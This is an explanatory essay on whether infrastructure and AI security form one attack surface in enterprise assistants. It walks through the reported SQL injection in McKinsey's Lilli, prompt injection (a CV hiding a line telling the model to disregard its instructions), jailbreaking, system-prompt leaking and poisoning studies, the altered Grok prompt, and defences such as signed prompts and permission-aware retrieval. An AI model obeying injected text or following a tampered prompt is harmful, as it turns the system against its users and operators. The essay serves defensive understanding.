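# Do infrastructure security and AI security form a single attack surface in enterprise AI systems?

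## What does it mean to call the two a single attack surface?

An enterprise AI system is a language model that a company has connected to its own software and data, usually as an assistant for employees or customers. Most of what surrounds the model is ordinary software and infrastructure, such as a website, a database, cloud accounts, and programs that pass messages between them. Infrastructure security protects the confidentiality, integrity and availability of these parts, which means that only the right people can read or change them and that they work when needed.

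AI security is a younger field that aims to keep an adversary from controlling or extracting a model's knowledge, outputs or actions. AI safety is broader because it also covers harm that involves no adversary, such as when a model pursues a goal its developers never intended.

The convergence thesis is the claim that infrastructure security and AI security form one attack surface in enterprise AI systems. An attack surface is, roughly, all the points at which an attacker can put data into a system, take data out or make the system act. The thesis became prominent in 2026, after researchers reported that a database flaw in Lilli, the internal assistant of the consultancy McKinsey, had exposed its instructions and data. Whether the thesis is true depends a good deal on what someone means by it.

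### One question, from browser to answer

Suppose an employee asks the company's assistant how much notice the company must give to cancel a contract with a certain supplier.

The browser sends the question to the application server, the program that runs the assistant, along with a token that identifies the user. The server checks the token and fetches the earlier messages in the conversation from its database. In many designs, it also fetches the system prompt from the database. The system prompt contains the standing instructions that an operator gives a language model before any user message, such as "answer only from company documents". Other operators keep it in the program's code or in a configuration file.

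The question then goes to the retrieval pipeline. This software has already split the company's documents into passages, turned each passage into a list of numbers (an embedding) and saved the embeddings in a vector store, a database in which similar passages lie close together. It turns the question into an embedding too and retrieves the nearest passages. A well-designed pipeline also checks whether the employee is allowed to open the documents those passages came from.

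The application server joins the system prompt, the conversation, the passages and the question into one long text and sends it to the AI gateway, a server that passes requests from a company's applications to several model providers and holds the keys for them. Microsoft (2026), reporting on break-ins at three AI systems, says that LiteLLM, a common gateway, may hold or fetch provider keys, its own master key, records of the keys it has issued to teams, database connection strings (an address, often with a password), routing settings and policy data. Microsoft advises treating a gateway as a store of the most sensitive kind of secrets.

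The model then receives everything as one sequence of tokens (words or fragments of words) and computes a likely continuation. In this respect the assistant differs from older software. *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, by David C for Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, explains that nothing inside the model separates instructions from data, and that the model only predicts the next token. An engineer can put labels around the retrieved passages, but the model processes those labels as tokens too.

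The continuation may be an answer or a request to use a tool, such as to look up the contract register, send an email or start a workflow. Other software carries out the request, often with its own credentials, which give it broader access than the employee has. The assistant can then become a confused deputy, a program that an attacker manipulates into using its legitimate privileges on the attacker's behalf. Finally, the server returns the answer, the browser displays it as part of a web page, and the question and answer are saved in the conversation history and the logs.

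The table lists what each part holds and who can write to it when nothing has gone wrong. Real systems vary, and small ones merge several of these parts.

| Part | What it stores | Who can write to it |
|---|---|---|
| Web interface | Login token, displayed page | The user, and anyone whose text the page displays |
| Application server | Code, settings, credentials for the other parts | Developers and administrators |
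| Database | Accounts, conversations, often system prompts | The application server on behalf of every user; administrators |
| Retrieval pipeline and vector store | Pieces of documents, embeddings, permission labels | The indexing software and, through it, anyone who can edit or send in a document |
| AI gateway | Provider keys, issued keys, routing settings | Administrators |
| Model | Trained weights; for one request, the assembled text | The provider (weights); every author of a passage in the request (text) |
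| Tools and workflow engines | Credentials, workflow definitions, results | Administrators and workflow authors; outsiders whose emails or web pages a tool fetches |
| Answer and logs | Past questions and answers | The user and the model, and so indirectly everyone whose text the model received |

The supplier in the example has no account at the company. But if the supplier emails a revised contract and someone files it, the supplier's text goes into the vector store and from there to the model. The employee sees none of this. In *Shifting from Injection to Interaction*, a survey of 105 studies of web and language-model security, Singh, Abuadbba and colleagues (2026) emphasize that the user deals only with a visible web page, while a failure can come from the way the page, the embedding model, the vector store and the application logic interact.

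### Four basic attacks

Programs send commands to most databases in a language called SQL. In SQL injection, an attacker changes a command through input that the program inserts into it. Suppose the assistant has a search box for saved documents, and the server inserts the typed words into a fixed command to return the documents that belong to this user and have that title. In SQL a quotation mark ends a piece of data. If the typed words include one, the database treats whatever follows as part of the command, so the attacker can add a condition that is always true and receive everyone's documents. According to MITRE's *CWE-89*, an entry in a public catalogue of software weaknesses, an attacker may also alter or delete records, log in as someone else or, on some databases, run commands on the server itself. The standard repair is a parameterised query, in which the program sends the command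 and the typed words separately and the database never interprets the words as a command.

Broken object-level authorization, in which a program returns a record without checking that the caller may see it, needs no such trick. An employee opens conversation 5120, changes the number in the address to 5121, and gets a colleague's conversation. In the example in *API 01:2023 — Broken object level authorization*, a caller swaps one shop's name for another's in a web address and receives the other shop's financial information. ISACA's *Reviewing the 2023 OWASP API Top 10* puts this fault first on the list of risks to programming interfaces that OWASP, a security non-profit, published in 2023. Developers may keep making the mistake partly because they have no standard place to write down the access rules. *OpenAPI Specification Extended Security Scheme* (2022) points out that the usual format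 for describing a web interface has no way to represent individual objects, and so no way to specify who may open each one.

Prompt injection is text that a model reads as data but follows as an instruction. David C gives the example of an AI assistant that scores CVs for a recruiter. A candidate hides a line in the CV that tells the model to disregard its instructions and approve the candidate, and the model does so. This is indirect prompt injection, because the text arrives in a document, web page or message. In direct prompt injection, the user types the text.

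In jailbreaking, a user gets a model to produce something that its developer trained it to refuse or its operator told it to refuse. For example, an employee whose request the assistant refused might get the same content by asking for it as dialogue in a novel. People often use "jailbreaking" and "prompt injection" interchangeably, but prompt injection targets the application built on the model rather than the restrictions on the model. It often harms a user who has done nothing wrong, and the injected instruction can be something the model would do for anyone who asked, such as sending an email.

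SQL injection and broken object-level authorization are long-standing infrastructure security problems, while prompt injection and jailbreaking came with language models. The convergence thesis is about what happens when all four are possible in one system.

### An attack surface is not a threat model

Writers on security use "attack surface" loosely. *Attack Surface Definitions* (Theisen, Munaiah and colleagues, 2018) reviewed 644 works that contain the phrase and found that 71% neither defined it nor cited a definition. The definitions it found fell into six groups. People can therefore disagree about whether two things share an attack surface simply because they define the term differently.

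The term "attack surface" entered software security with Howard (2003), in *Fending Off Future Attacks by Reducing Attack Surface*. Howard, a security manager at Microsoft, found that nobody could say how much safer a new version of Windows was than the old one, and measured exposure instead. The method listed 17 kinds of feature that attackers had targeted in the past, such as open network connections and services that run by default, and gave each a weight between 0.1 and 1. Windows 2000 scored 348.9 and Windows Server 2003 scored 173.9. The score measures how much there is to attack, not whether any of it is faulty. Howard compares this to banks, which always attract robbers but don't all have weak vaults. A year later, Howard's *Attack Surface* defined the term as the "union of code, interfaces, services, protocols, and practices available to all users", with most attention to whatever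 people can reach without logging in.

Manadhata and Wing (2011), in *A Formal Model for a System’s Attack Surface*, made this exact. They treat a system and its surroundings as abstract machines that exchange inputs and outputs. The surroundings consist of other systems, a store of shared data, and a user who plays the attacker. The system's attack surface is then a triple ⟨M, C, I⟩:

- M is the set of entry points and exit points, the pieces of code that receive data from outside or send data out.
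- C is the set of channels, such as network connections, through which an outsider can reach that code.
- I is the set of untrusted data items. These are lasting items, such as files and database records, that the system shares with the attacker, so that either can read what the other has written.

Code that never touches the outside world is still an indirect entry point, and belongs to M, if outside data reaches it through other code. In the assistant, the code that calls the model is therefore on the attack surface if the supplier's contract can reach it. A database record also counts as a way in, even though the attacker never connects to the program that later reads it.

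Manadhata and Wing also prove that if systems A and B are alike except that A's attack surface contains all of B's and something more, then every attack possible on B is also possible on A, along with at least one other. This is because the extra item takes part in some sequence of actions that cannot occur in B. So a company that adds a retrieval pipeline to an existing website without removing anything gives attackers more to try. The theorem does not measure how bad the new attacks are. To assess that, Manadhata and Wing weigh each item by the damage it allows and the effort an attacker needs to gain the necessary access rights.

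They deliberately leave the attacker's skill and resources out of the definition. Those belong in a threat model, a written account of what a team wants to protect, from whom, which routes an attacker could take to reach it, and what blocks each one. The *threat modeling* entry in the glossary of NIST, the US standards agency, describes the activity as a form of risk assessment that covers both attack and defense. Howard's *Threat Models Improve Your Security Process* reduces it to four tasks: draw how data flows through the software, look for threats to each element of the drawing, deal with each threat, and check that nothing is missing. For every entry point, the team notes who can reach it over the network, what login it requires, and what privileges the code behind it has. A port that is open to anyone on the internet and leads to code with full control of the machine goes to the top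 of the list.

A system has an attack surface whether or not anyone has described it, whereas a threat model is a document that can be wrong or out of date. In Howard's example, a team that adds a login to protect an entry point needs to revise its threat model, because the system now contains a login process and a store of passwords. Two teams can also write separate threat models of the same surface, so showing that an assistant has one attack surface does not show that it needs a single threat model.

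Under Manadhata and Wing's definition, an attack surface belongs to a system in an environment, and the analyst chooses both. If the system is the model alone, its surface consists of the text that goes in and the text that comes out, and the database is part of the environment. The analyst can also treat the whole assistant as the system, which makes the model one more component that outside data can reach. NIST's *attack surface* entry allows the same choice, since it covers points on the boundary of a system, a component or an environment. When the system is the whole assistant, the convergence thesis is true by definition and therefore uninformative. To be worth arguing about, it has to be a claim about how attacks and defences work.

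### Three claims in one

It says at least three things of that kind, and a person can accept some of them and reject the rest.

The overlap claim is that one flaw can be both a data-security failure and an AI-security failure. A single well-documented case would prove it, but that case would need to trace both effects to the same flaw and show that one repair ends both. Suppose an injection flaw lets an intruder read conversations, and a separate mistake in the permissions lets the same intruder rewrite the system prompt. Those are two flaws on the same server, so they would not prove the claim.

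The overlap claim would be weaker if the reported cases kept turning out, on inspection, to be separate faults, or if the AI half turned out to be a new label for an old problem. The second concern is reasonable. MITRE records that in 2008 attackers used the same SQL injection string against many web servers and altered the sites to serve malicious code. A database flaw changed what a system delivered to its users years before anyone attached a language model to a website. Anyone who holds that a rewritten system prompt is a different kind of failure has to explain the difference.

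The path claim is that attacks can cross between infrastructure and model, so a threat model that covers only one side misses some of them. An attack could cross in either direction. An intruder might alter a stored document to change the assistant's answers, or plant text that leads the model to misuse a tool and so reach a server. Evidence for the claim would be attacks, recorded in the wild or reproduced in a laboratory, that required at least one step on each side. Some attacks on AI infrastructure do not meet this standard. In the break-ins Microsoft describes, for example, some intruders used the machines to mine cryptocurrency, which they could have done on any server.

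The second half of the path claim is about what threat models miss, so crossings alone would not establish the claim. Suppose the infrastructure team treats all model output as untrusted input, and the AI team treats every retrieved passage as possibly hostile. Both teams have then included the crossing point in their threat models, and the two models together might catch everything that a joint one would. Better evidence would be an attack that competent people on both sides overlooked because each side assumed the other was responsible for it. Such evidence is harder to find than a list of attacks, because it requires knowing what the defenders had written down beforehand.

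The sufficiency claim is the most ambitious. It holds that the ordinary methods of infrastructure security are enough to secure the whole system if they are applied throughout it. Those methods include parameterised queries, permission checks on every record, accounts with no more privilege than they need, timely patching and log review. One serious attack that succeeded with all of these properly in place would count against the claim, because it covers the whole system. Jailbreaking is an obvious candidate. The user has a valid account, opens no forbidden record and runs no forbidden command, so there may be no ordinary control for the attack to break. Assistants in which these controls kept the damage tolerable even after an attacker had steered the model would be evidence for the claim.

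Whether the sufficiency claim holds depends on what "secure" means. David C thinks developers may never be able to rule out prompt injection the way parameterised queries rule out SQL injection, which counts against the claim if a secure assistant is one that no attacker can steer. The safeguards David C puts first are fixed limits, outside the model, on what the system can do, and a rule that a model handling an outsider's text should have no more privileges than the outsider. An infrastructure engineer would recognise both as least privilege. If "secure" means only that an attacker gains very little by steering the model, the claim is still open and has to be tested on systems whose tools and data are worth stealing.

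## If system prompts sit in a database, is a database flaw also an AI failure?

There is good evidence that the Lilli case involved a serious flaw in a web service, which exposed employees' conversations. The case would also show infrastructure and AI security overlapping if the same flaw let an intruder rewrite the instructions of the assistant those employees relied on. That part is an inference, and it depends on details of McKinsey's database that neither side has published.

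### How CodeWall got in

Lilli offers chat, document analysis and search over McKinsey's own research. The main account of the break-in, CodeWall's *How We Hacked McKinsey's AI Platform*, reports that the firm has more than 43,000 employees and that Lilli handles over 500,000 prompts a month. CodeWall sells security testing by AI agents, which are language models that use software tools and choose their own next steps. Its founder, Paul Price, is its only employee, according to the Financial Times' *McKinsey rushes to fix AI system after hacker exposes flaws*.

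CodeWall presents the agent as having picked McKinsey itself. But Price told The Stack, a technology news site, that McKinsey was among a model's suggestions when Price asked it for high-profile organisations that publish rules for outside security testers.

On 28 February 2026 the agent started with a domain name and no login. It found that McKinsey had left the documentation for Lilli's programming interface public. The documentation described more than 200 endpoints (the addresses at which a program accepts requests). Of these, 22 required no login, and one of those 22 recorded users' searches in the database.

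Requests to an endpoint like this usually arrive as JSON, a format in which every value has a field name. A search request might contain a field called "query" with the value "supplier contracts". Lilli's developers had parameterised the values, but their code inserted the field names directly into the SQL, and a caller can change those too.

Parameterised queries cannot fix this flaw. In *McKinsey's Lilli Looks More Like an API Security Failure*, D'Angelo, a co-founder of the AI-testing company Promptfoo, cites OWASP guidance that placeholders protect values but not table names, column names or sort orders. The database has to know which columns a command will use before preparing it, so a placeholder cannot stand in for a column name. The usual fix is to reject any field name that is not on a fixed list. D'Angelo also points to a similar flaw, recorded in 2026 in the content management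 system Payload CMS, that makes CodeWall's description more plausible.

The agent detected that database error messages repeated the field names it sent word for word. It then tried fifteen variations, learning a little more about the command from each error, until live data appeared in the replies. CodeWall reports that the agent had full read and write access within two hours, and Price put the cost at $20 of model usage. According to Price, McKinsey's own tools and outside testers had missed the flaw for more than two years. CodeWall also ran ZAP, a widely used scanner, which found nothing.

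The agent then combined the injection with broken object-level authorization to read individual employees' search histories. CodeWall documented 27 findings in total, so Lilli's security problems went beyond a single flaw.

CodeWall emailed McKinsey on 1 March. The next day McKinsey's security chief asked for the evidence, and the firm closed the open endpoints, took a development environment offline and withdrew the public documentation. CodeWall published its account on 9 March, with these figures among others:

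| Item | CodeWall's count | What remains unsettled |
|---|---|---|
| Chat messages | 46.5 million, in plain text | Whether the agent retrieved them or only counted them |
| Files | 728,000 | Whether the agent could open them or only see their names |
| User accounts | 57,000 | Which details it could read |
| Pieces of documents for retrieval | 3.68 million, with storage paths | How much of the text it read |
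| Prompt and model configurations | 95, across 12 types of model | How many are system prompts, and whether the agent could change them |
| Traffic through outside AI services | 1.1 million files and 217,000 agent messages | Which flaw exposed it |

### What the public evidence supports

In *CodeWall says it hacked McKinsey's AI platform*, the security analyst Edward Kiledjian finds the vulnerability credible but the claimed scale unproven. CodeWall published no attack strings, screenshots or file hashes. An intruder can often learn how many rows a table has without reading any of them, so the counts may show what the agent could have reached rather than what it saw. Kiledjian also doubts the claimed speed, because injection without visible results usually extracts data slowly. Detailed error messages would have helped, but CodeWall gives too little detail to support its claim of full write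 access after fifteen attempts.

In a statement of 11 March, McKinsey (2026) confirmed a vulnerability and said it had fixed the problem within hours. Its investigation, supported by a forensics firm, found no evidence that the researcher or any other unauthorised party had accessed client data or confidential client information. McKinsey did not mention employees' chat messages, system prompts or write access.

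The two accounts can both be true if the agent read some employee records, counted the messages and stopped. According to the Financial Times, CodeWall said the agent stopped trying to access files once it had found the problems.

The accounts conflict over whether the files were exposed. A person close to McKinsey told the Financial Times that the firm stored the files separately and that they were "never at risk". By that account, only the file names were exposed. CodeWall says anyone who knew where to look could use those names to download the files. Either way, separate storage would not have protected everything, because the 3.68 million retrieval pieces are extracts from documents.

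CodeWall has an interest in a dramatic story, and its post ends with an invitation to customers. But McKinsey confirmed the flaw, and Price says McKinsey's team read and amended the post before agreeing to a publication date. If so, McKinsey had a chance to object to the figures.

The evidence is weakest for the prompts, which matter most here. CodeWall first lists the 95 configurations among things the agent found when it "didn't stop at SQL", then says that Lilli's prompts were in the same database the injection had reached. The overlap claim depends on the second statement, because otherwise some other flaw may have exposed the prompts. Later accounts stated the claim more firmly than CodeWall did. Wharton's *Two Early 2026 AI Exposures* (2026), by Jon Iwry, reports that the agent gained access to "95 writable system prompts", but CodeWall's count of 95 includes model settings as well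 as prompts.

No one has reported any change to the prompts. CodeWall writes only that an attacker "could have rewritten" them, and describes its testing as limited to verification.

### From an injection flaw to a rewritten prompt

CodeWall says the rewrite would have taken one UPDATE command in one web request. That can be true of a system like Lilli, but an injection flaw alone does not make it true. Even if an assistant has the same faulty search endpoint and keeps its prompts in the same database, whether an intruder can change what the assistant does depends on at least three more things.

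The first is what the application's database account is allowed to do. A database gives each account separate rights to read, add, change and delete rows in each table. Lilli's endpoint recorded searches, so its account must have been able to add rows to one table, but that does not mean it could change rows in another. If the account could only read the prompt table, the database would reject the intruder's UPDATE. Many applications, however, use one powerful account for everything because it is easier to set up. CodeWall's *How We Hacked Bain's Competitive Intelligence Platform* describes how its agent found an injection at another consultancy that ran under such an account. The account had hundreds of permissions and could read and write across 11 databases.

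The second is whether the intruder can get a new command to run. The flaw lets the intruder alter a command that adds a search record, but changing a prompt would normally take a separate command after it. Many database drivers, the libraries that connect a program to a database, accept only one command per call unless a developer turns that protection off. Others insert the values themselves and send the database a single piece of text, which may contain several commands. An intruder can sometimes get around a one-command limit, because some databases allow a command to contain another that changes data, or to call a stored function that does. CodeWall names neither the database nor the driver.

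The effect of an edit also depends on when the server reads the prompt. If it fetches the prompt for every request, an edit affects the next question anyone asks. If it loads prompts at startup and keeps them in memory, the edit has no effect until the server restarts or the copy expires. Caching also delays the repair, because the server may keep using the altered prompt after an administrator has corrected the row.

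A tester can check the first condition without changing anything, because databases keep a readable list of each account's rights. CodeWall may have done this, and "full read and write access" may accurately describe what it found. But it hasn't published the check, so outsiders cannot tell whether it verified the right to edit prompts or made a reasonable guess.

### Would an edited prompt leave a trace?

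CodeWall adds that a modified prompt "leaves no log trail", with no changed files or unusual processes. Kiledjian calls this too absolute, because whether the change leaves a trace depends on the victim's audit logs, version records and monitoring.

A database usually writes every change to a transaction log for crash recovery. That log would contain the edit, but many installations discard it after hours or days. An audit log, which records which account issued each command, is more useful to an investigator, but administrators often have to switch it on. Even then, the edit would appear under the application's own account, so someone would have to notice that a routine for saving searches had changed a prompt. Web server logs would show the request, but they often omit its body, which is where the malicious field name would be.

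The failed attempts before a successful edit are easier to find than the edit itself. CodeWall says the agent learned how the command was structured from a series of database errors, and many databases log failed commands by default. A burst of malformed commands from an endpoint that normally produces none is a good reason for an alert.

Version history helps only if the intruder cannot reach it. Some applications save the old text whenever an administrator edits a prompt on a settings page, but an injected command bypasses that page, so the history would show no edit. If the history is in the same database, the intruder may be able to alter it too. A copy in a separate version-control system is much better evidence because an engineer can compare it with the live prompt line by line, and last week's backup would be almost as useful.

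So CodeWall's claim holds for the tools that watch files, processes and software releases, but not for databases in general. McKinsey's finding of "no evidence" is also only as reliable as the logs behind it, which McKinsey did not describe.

### Reading a prompt and rewriting it

Reading a system prompt is a loss of confidentiality, while rewriting one is a loss of integrity. CodeWall's report on Bain describes a clear loss of confidentiality. Any logged-in user could find the platform's system prompt, 18,621 characters of report methods and database definitions, in a conversation's metadata. CodeWall does not claim that anyone could change the prompt.

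An attacker rarely needs a database flaw to read a system prompt. Yang, Zeng and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding and Mitigating Prompt Leaking Attacks in Real-World LLM-Based Applications*, tested 200 public applications on each of six commercial platforms. They sent each adversarial query ten times and counted a leak only if the developer confirmed it, or if at least seven responses gave consistent text that two researchers agreed was the prompt. On each platform, between 81% and 93.5% of the applications leaked their prompts. About half of the developers whose prompts leaked had included instructions in them against disclosure.

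Serpa, Rocha and Pedrini (2026) found a similar result in the models themselves. In *Eight in Ten LLMs Leak System-Prompt Secrets*, 296 of 363 models leaked a secret placed in their system prompt. The paper quotes OWASP's advice that a system prompt "should not be considered a secret".

The damage depends on what the prompt contains. Yang and colleagues found access secrets, such as keys for other companies' services, in 1.6% of the leaked prompts. One travel-planning application's prompt included its mapping key, which anyone who extracted the prompt could use. Attackers far more often get the product's working rules.

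Patsakis, Argyropoulos and Alepis (2026), in *Configuration, Not Conscience*, classified the contents of 407 prompts, most of them leaked. About 58% of the words concerned tools and protocols, and about 5% concerned safety policy. The classifier was correct on only 35 of 48 sample passages, but the gap is wide enough to support their view that prompts resemble configuration files more than statements of values.

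Some companies publish their system prompts, so it is hard to treat every disclosure as a security failure. According to the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator System Prompt Transparency* (2025), Anthropic has published the prompts for its Claude apps since August 2024, and xAI publishes those for its chatbot Grok. The published versions may be incomplete. Patsakis and colleagues compared official and leaked prompts for five Claude models and found that the official versions averaged about 3,100 words and the leaked ones about 20,200. Most of the additional text described tools.

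Publishing a prompt gives nobody the power to change it. A user who talks a model out of its instructions normally affects that user's own conversation, whereas someone who rewrites the stored prompt affects every later conversation that uses it. Guo and Cai (2025), in *System Prompt Poisoning*, study this second attack. Among the ways to reach the prompt, they list a known software flaw in the application and a vulnerable third-party library. They define the attack as follows, where f is the model's response, sᵗ the original prompt, sᵖ the altered one and X a set of user inputs:

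∃ sᵖ, X such that ∀ xᵢ ∈ X, f(sᵖ, xᵢ) ≠ f(sᵗ, xᵢ)

In words, there is an altered prompt sᵖ and some set of inputs for which every answer changes. This definition of an attack is too broad, because an honest correction to a prompt also satisfies it and the set may contain a single input. But it captures the fact that the attacker chooses sᵖ once, without seeing later inputs.

Guo and Cai tested altered prompts on five models of the time, including GPT-4o and DeepSeek-R1, without breaking into any system. Blunt instructions worked on every task they tried. When the altered prompt stated that submitted code had no vulnerabilities, the model missed faults it had found before. The attack needed no jailbreak because the instruction contained nothing a model would refuse.

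Subtler changes were less reliable. Worked examples with hidden reasoning errors misled some models but had little effect on others, especially the smaller reasoning model. Asking the model to reason step by step protected users only if they also supplied the correct steps in detail. Newer models may resist the faulty examples better, but there is less reason to expect them to resist a plain instruction in the system prompt, since developers train models to follow those.

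Attackers have already made lasting changes to stored instructions. Drimel (2026), in *Hidden AI instructions could create a new enterprise security risk*, describes Haiou, a software bundle for OpenAI's coding agent Codex that rewrites the agent's trusted instructions so that it advertises an outside AI gateway. Some users presumably install the bundle themselves because it offers a jailbreak. The attack does not involve a database.

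### Grok's prompt in May 2025

The best-known change to a live system prompt involved no reported software flaw. In May 2025, Grok began bringing up claims of "white genocide" in South Africa in replies on the social network X, including replies to questions about business software. xAI said in a statement, which VentureBeat printed in full, that someone had made an "unauthorized modification" to the prompt of its Grok reply bot at about 3:15 a.m. Pacific time on 14 May. The change directed Grok to give a specific response on a political topic.

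xAI already had a review process for prompt changes, and by its account somebody circumvented it. The company promised checks to stop employees from changing the prompt without review, a team to watch Grok's answers around the clock, and publication of the prompts on the code-sharing site GitHub. It named nobody and did not explain how the change got past the reviewers, so the account is incomplete, and it comes from the company that had failed to prevent the change. Grok's own posts blaming a "rogue employee" are no help, since a chatbot has no special knowledge of who edited its prompt.

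xAI had also blamed an unauthorised change three months earlier, in February, when Grok briefly censored some sources, according to Engadget's *Grok kept talking about 'white genocide' due to an 'unauthorized modification'*. Igor Babuschkin, an xAI co-founder, said at the time that an employee had made the change without asking anyone, believing it would help.

People noticed the May edit quickly because it made Grok insert South African politics into unrelated conversations, and users posted screenshots. They would be much less likely to notice an edit that made a consulting assistant slightly too optimistic about one industry.

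Publishing prompts also turned out to be a weak check. NPR reported in *Elon Musk's AI chatbot, Grok, started calling itself 'MechaHitler'* (2025) that xAI removed a directive from Grok's prompt in July 2025 after another round of offensive output. But Willison notes in *Grok 4 Heavy won't reveal its system prompt* that some of the text xAI blamed for the output had never appeared in its published prompts. xAI updated the public copy by hand, and Willison suggests updating it automatically whenever a new prompt goes live, so that readers see what the model receives.

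Even if a company fixed every injection flaw in an enterprise assistant, someone with the right password and a way around review could still change the system prompt. Infrastructure teams face the same problem with software releases, and they address it by requiring a second person's approval and removing the means to skip it.

### How to protect stored prompts

The simplest protection is to keep prompts out of the application's database. Developers store them with the program's code, a colleague reviews each change, and the release process copies the approved text to the servers. An intruder who can write to the database then has no prompt to edit. Edits become slower, though, because correcting even one sentence takes a release. Patsakis and colleagues found that successive versions of a vendor's prompt often differed by thousands of words. Changes that large help explain why product teams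 want a quick way to edit prompts, and they are also a good reason to keep a history of versions.

*Prompt as a Data Type* (Martins, 2026) proposes a database that stores prompts as ordinary values so that it can rewrite them for better or cheaper results. The paper describes prompts as typically stored outside databases today, while CodeWall lists databases among the usual places. Neither source is a survey, so it is hard to say how many companies have a setup like Lilli's.

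A team that does keep prompts in a database can give the application that answers users read-only access to the prompt table and have a separate administration tool use its own account for edits. An intruder using an injection like the one in Lilli could then read the prompts but not change them, unless they found another flaw that gave them more rights. This is ordinary least privilege and takes little work, but the administration tool then needs strong protection of its own.

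Digital signatures can reveal a change that gets through anyway. *Prompt Fencing* (2025) gives the basic calculation:

σ = Sign(SK, H(C ‖ M))

C is the prompt's text and M is information about it, such as its type and source. The program joins the two and computes a hash H, a short value that changes if any character changes. It signs H with a private key SK to produce the signature σ. Before using the prompt, the server recomputes the hash and checks it against σ with the matching public key, and this check fails if an intruder has altered even a word.

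Signing protects a prompt only if the key is kept somewhere the compromised application cannot reach, such as the release system. Otherwise, the intruder can sign the altered prompt. A hash without a secret key is weaker, since whoever can rewrite the prompt can usually store a new hash next to it. The signature should also cover the assistant's name and a version number, and the server should check that both match the intended assistant and version. Without these checks, an intruder could restore an old prompt with a known weakness, or give one assistant another's instructions, and the signature would still be valid.

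The server also needs a rule for what happens when a check fails. *Skills as Verifiable Artifacts* (2026) describes one for agents' instruction files. At start-up, before the agent reads any outside input, the program checks that the file's signer is on a locked list of trusted signers and has authority for that kind of file. If any check fails, the program doesn't load the file and creates an audit record. *A2AS* (2025) similarly lets engineers reject a prompt whose hash doesn't match and log the full request. *Protecting Context and Prompts* (2026) extends signing to the prompts an agent writes for itself during a task, and records which earlier prompt each one came from. A survey by Singh and colleagues recommends the same combination of access control and cryptographic checks for system instructions.

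Checking the system prompt at start-up catches a change already made in storage. If the server rereads the prompt later, it has to check it again, because an intruder could have changed it after the first check.

*Prompt Fencing* calls a cryptographic check absolute, but that is true only of the text. A valid signature proves that the model received the approved words, but the model may still not follow them when a user or a retrieved document contradicts them. Signing also would not have stopped the Grok change if the person responsible could sign prompts. A team can cover part of that gap by asking the live assistant a fixed set of questions every day and comparing the answers with earlier ones, although this would miss a narrow change on a topic outside the set.

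### An old flaw or a new target?

Kiledjian and D'Angelo treat the Lilli incident as an ordinary application failure that happened to reach an AI system. Nobody tricked the model, and the flaws (public documentation, missing logins, SQL injection and broken object-level authorization) would have been just as bad on a payroll site. For D'Angelo, AI matters here because of the "blast radius", the extent of the damage once someone is inside.

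CodeWall and Wharton focus on the target of the attack. CodeWall calls prompts "the new Crown Jewel assets", and Iwry compares rewriting a prompt to tampering with a supplier, except that the tampering affects a company's reasoning. Rajat Rai, a security director at the Indian company Dream11, said in a comment published by The Stack that the agent got in through "classic AppSec failures" (application security failures), but that traditional security frameworks had no category for the risk of silently changing an assistant's answers.

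That last point goes too far, because infrastructure security has always covered the integrity of stored data, and programs have long taken their rules from database tables. If someone changes the credit limits in a bank's database, the bank's software makes different decisions. This is a closer precedent for a rewritten prompt than the websites that attackers altered in 2008, where any investigator could find the harmful code on the page.

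Prompts are still harder to check than credit limits. A database can reject a limit that is negative or absurdly high, but no similar rule separates a harmful sentence from a useful one, because a prompt is free text. One added sentence can also affect the assistant's answers on any subject and how it uses its tools. The usual automatic checks on stored data therefore protect prompts poorly, which makes it more important to control who can write them.

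Incident trackers don't settle the question. The AI Incident Database's *Incident 1412* lists Lilli under "AI system security vulnerabilities and attacks", but software assigned the category and the entry's only source is CodeWall's own report. The OECD's *AI Agent Breaches McKinsey's Internal AI Platform, Exposing Sensitive Data* (2026) counts it as an AI incident mainly because an AI agent carried out the attack. By that reasoning, a break-in at the payroll site by the same agent might also count.

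The mechanism behind the overlap claim is sound. If an assistant reads its prompt from a database, and the account behind a faulty endpoint can edit the table that holds it, then a single flaw exposes conversations and lets an attacker control the assistant. Fixing that flaw ends both problems. Lilli may have been such a system. Public evidence establishes the flaw and makes the exposure credible, but it doesn't establish that the account could edit prompts, so Lilli illustrates the overlap claim well but doesn't prove it.

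How a team classifies the flaw matters most after it is fixed. A team that sees only an application failure will repair the endpoint and work out which records someone read. Iwry would have the team also ask whether anyone altered the model's behaviour and whether staff need to check answers they have already used. In Lilli's case, it would have been reasonable to ask this about the whole time the flaw was open, more than two years by Price's account. McKinsey would have needed trustworthy copies of its old prompts to answer those questions.

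## Can a retrieval pipeline leak data and mislead the model through the same fault?

CodeWall found both system prompts and the pieces of documents used for retrieval in Lilli's database, and both could shape Lilli's answers. An intruder could leak data by reading the document pieces and mislead the model by changing them or adding new ones.

A single fault sometimes both leaks data and lets an attacker mislead the model, but less often than it might seem. At most stages of a pipeline, the usual leak and the usual way to mislead the model need separate fixes. The table shows how the test for the overlap claim applies to each stage.

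| Stage | How it can leak | How it can mislead | Would one repair end both? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ingestion (collecting documents) | The software copies a restricted folder | The software copies an outsider's file along with the company's own | Only if both came from a source nobody meant to index |
| Splitting | Pieces lose the record of who may read them | Pieces lose their author, their date or a note such as "withdrawn draft" | Partly: keeping these records helps with both, but later stages must check them |
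| Embedding | An intruder turns stored embeddings back into text | A tampered embedding model places an attacker's text next to trusted text | No |
| Storage | Strangers can read the vector store | Strangers can write to it | Yes, if one missing login allows both |
| Search | The user gets passages they may not open | A false passage ranks above the correct one | No: the user may have every right to open the false passage |
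| Insertion into the prompt | Confidential text leaves in the model's answer | The model follows an instruction in a passage | Yes, if the instruction causes the leak |

### How text loses its permissions

In an ordinary file system, permissions are attached to the file. Someone in human resources can open the salary review, but a colleague in sales gets an error. To build an index, a company often gives the ingestion software an account that can open every file. The file's permissions do not automatically carry over to the text in the vector store, so the software has to copy them onto every passage, and the search has to check them.

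Copied permissions also go out of date. If a manager removes someone from a project on Monday and the index next updates on Friday, the assistant can quote the project's files to that person until then.

*Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) describes the result as a collection of documents that other people wrote for other purposes, behind a search that takes no account of who is asking. Arceo and Narsing (2026), in *Securing the Agent*, write down what a safe search should return instead:

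{d ∈ D : relevance(q, d) > θ ∧ P(u, d) = permit}

Here D is the whole collection, q the question, θ a minimum relevance score, and P the rule that decides whether user u may read document d. An ordinary search applies only the relevance condition. A finance employee who asks about an engineering project gets the engineering documents because they match best.

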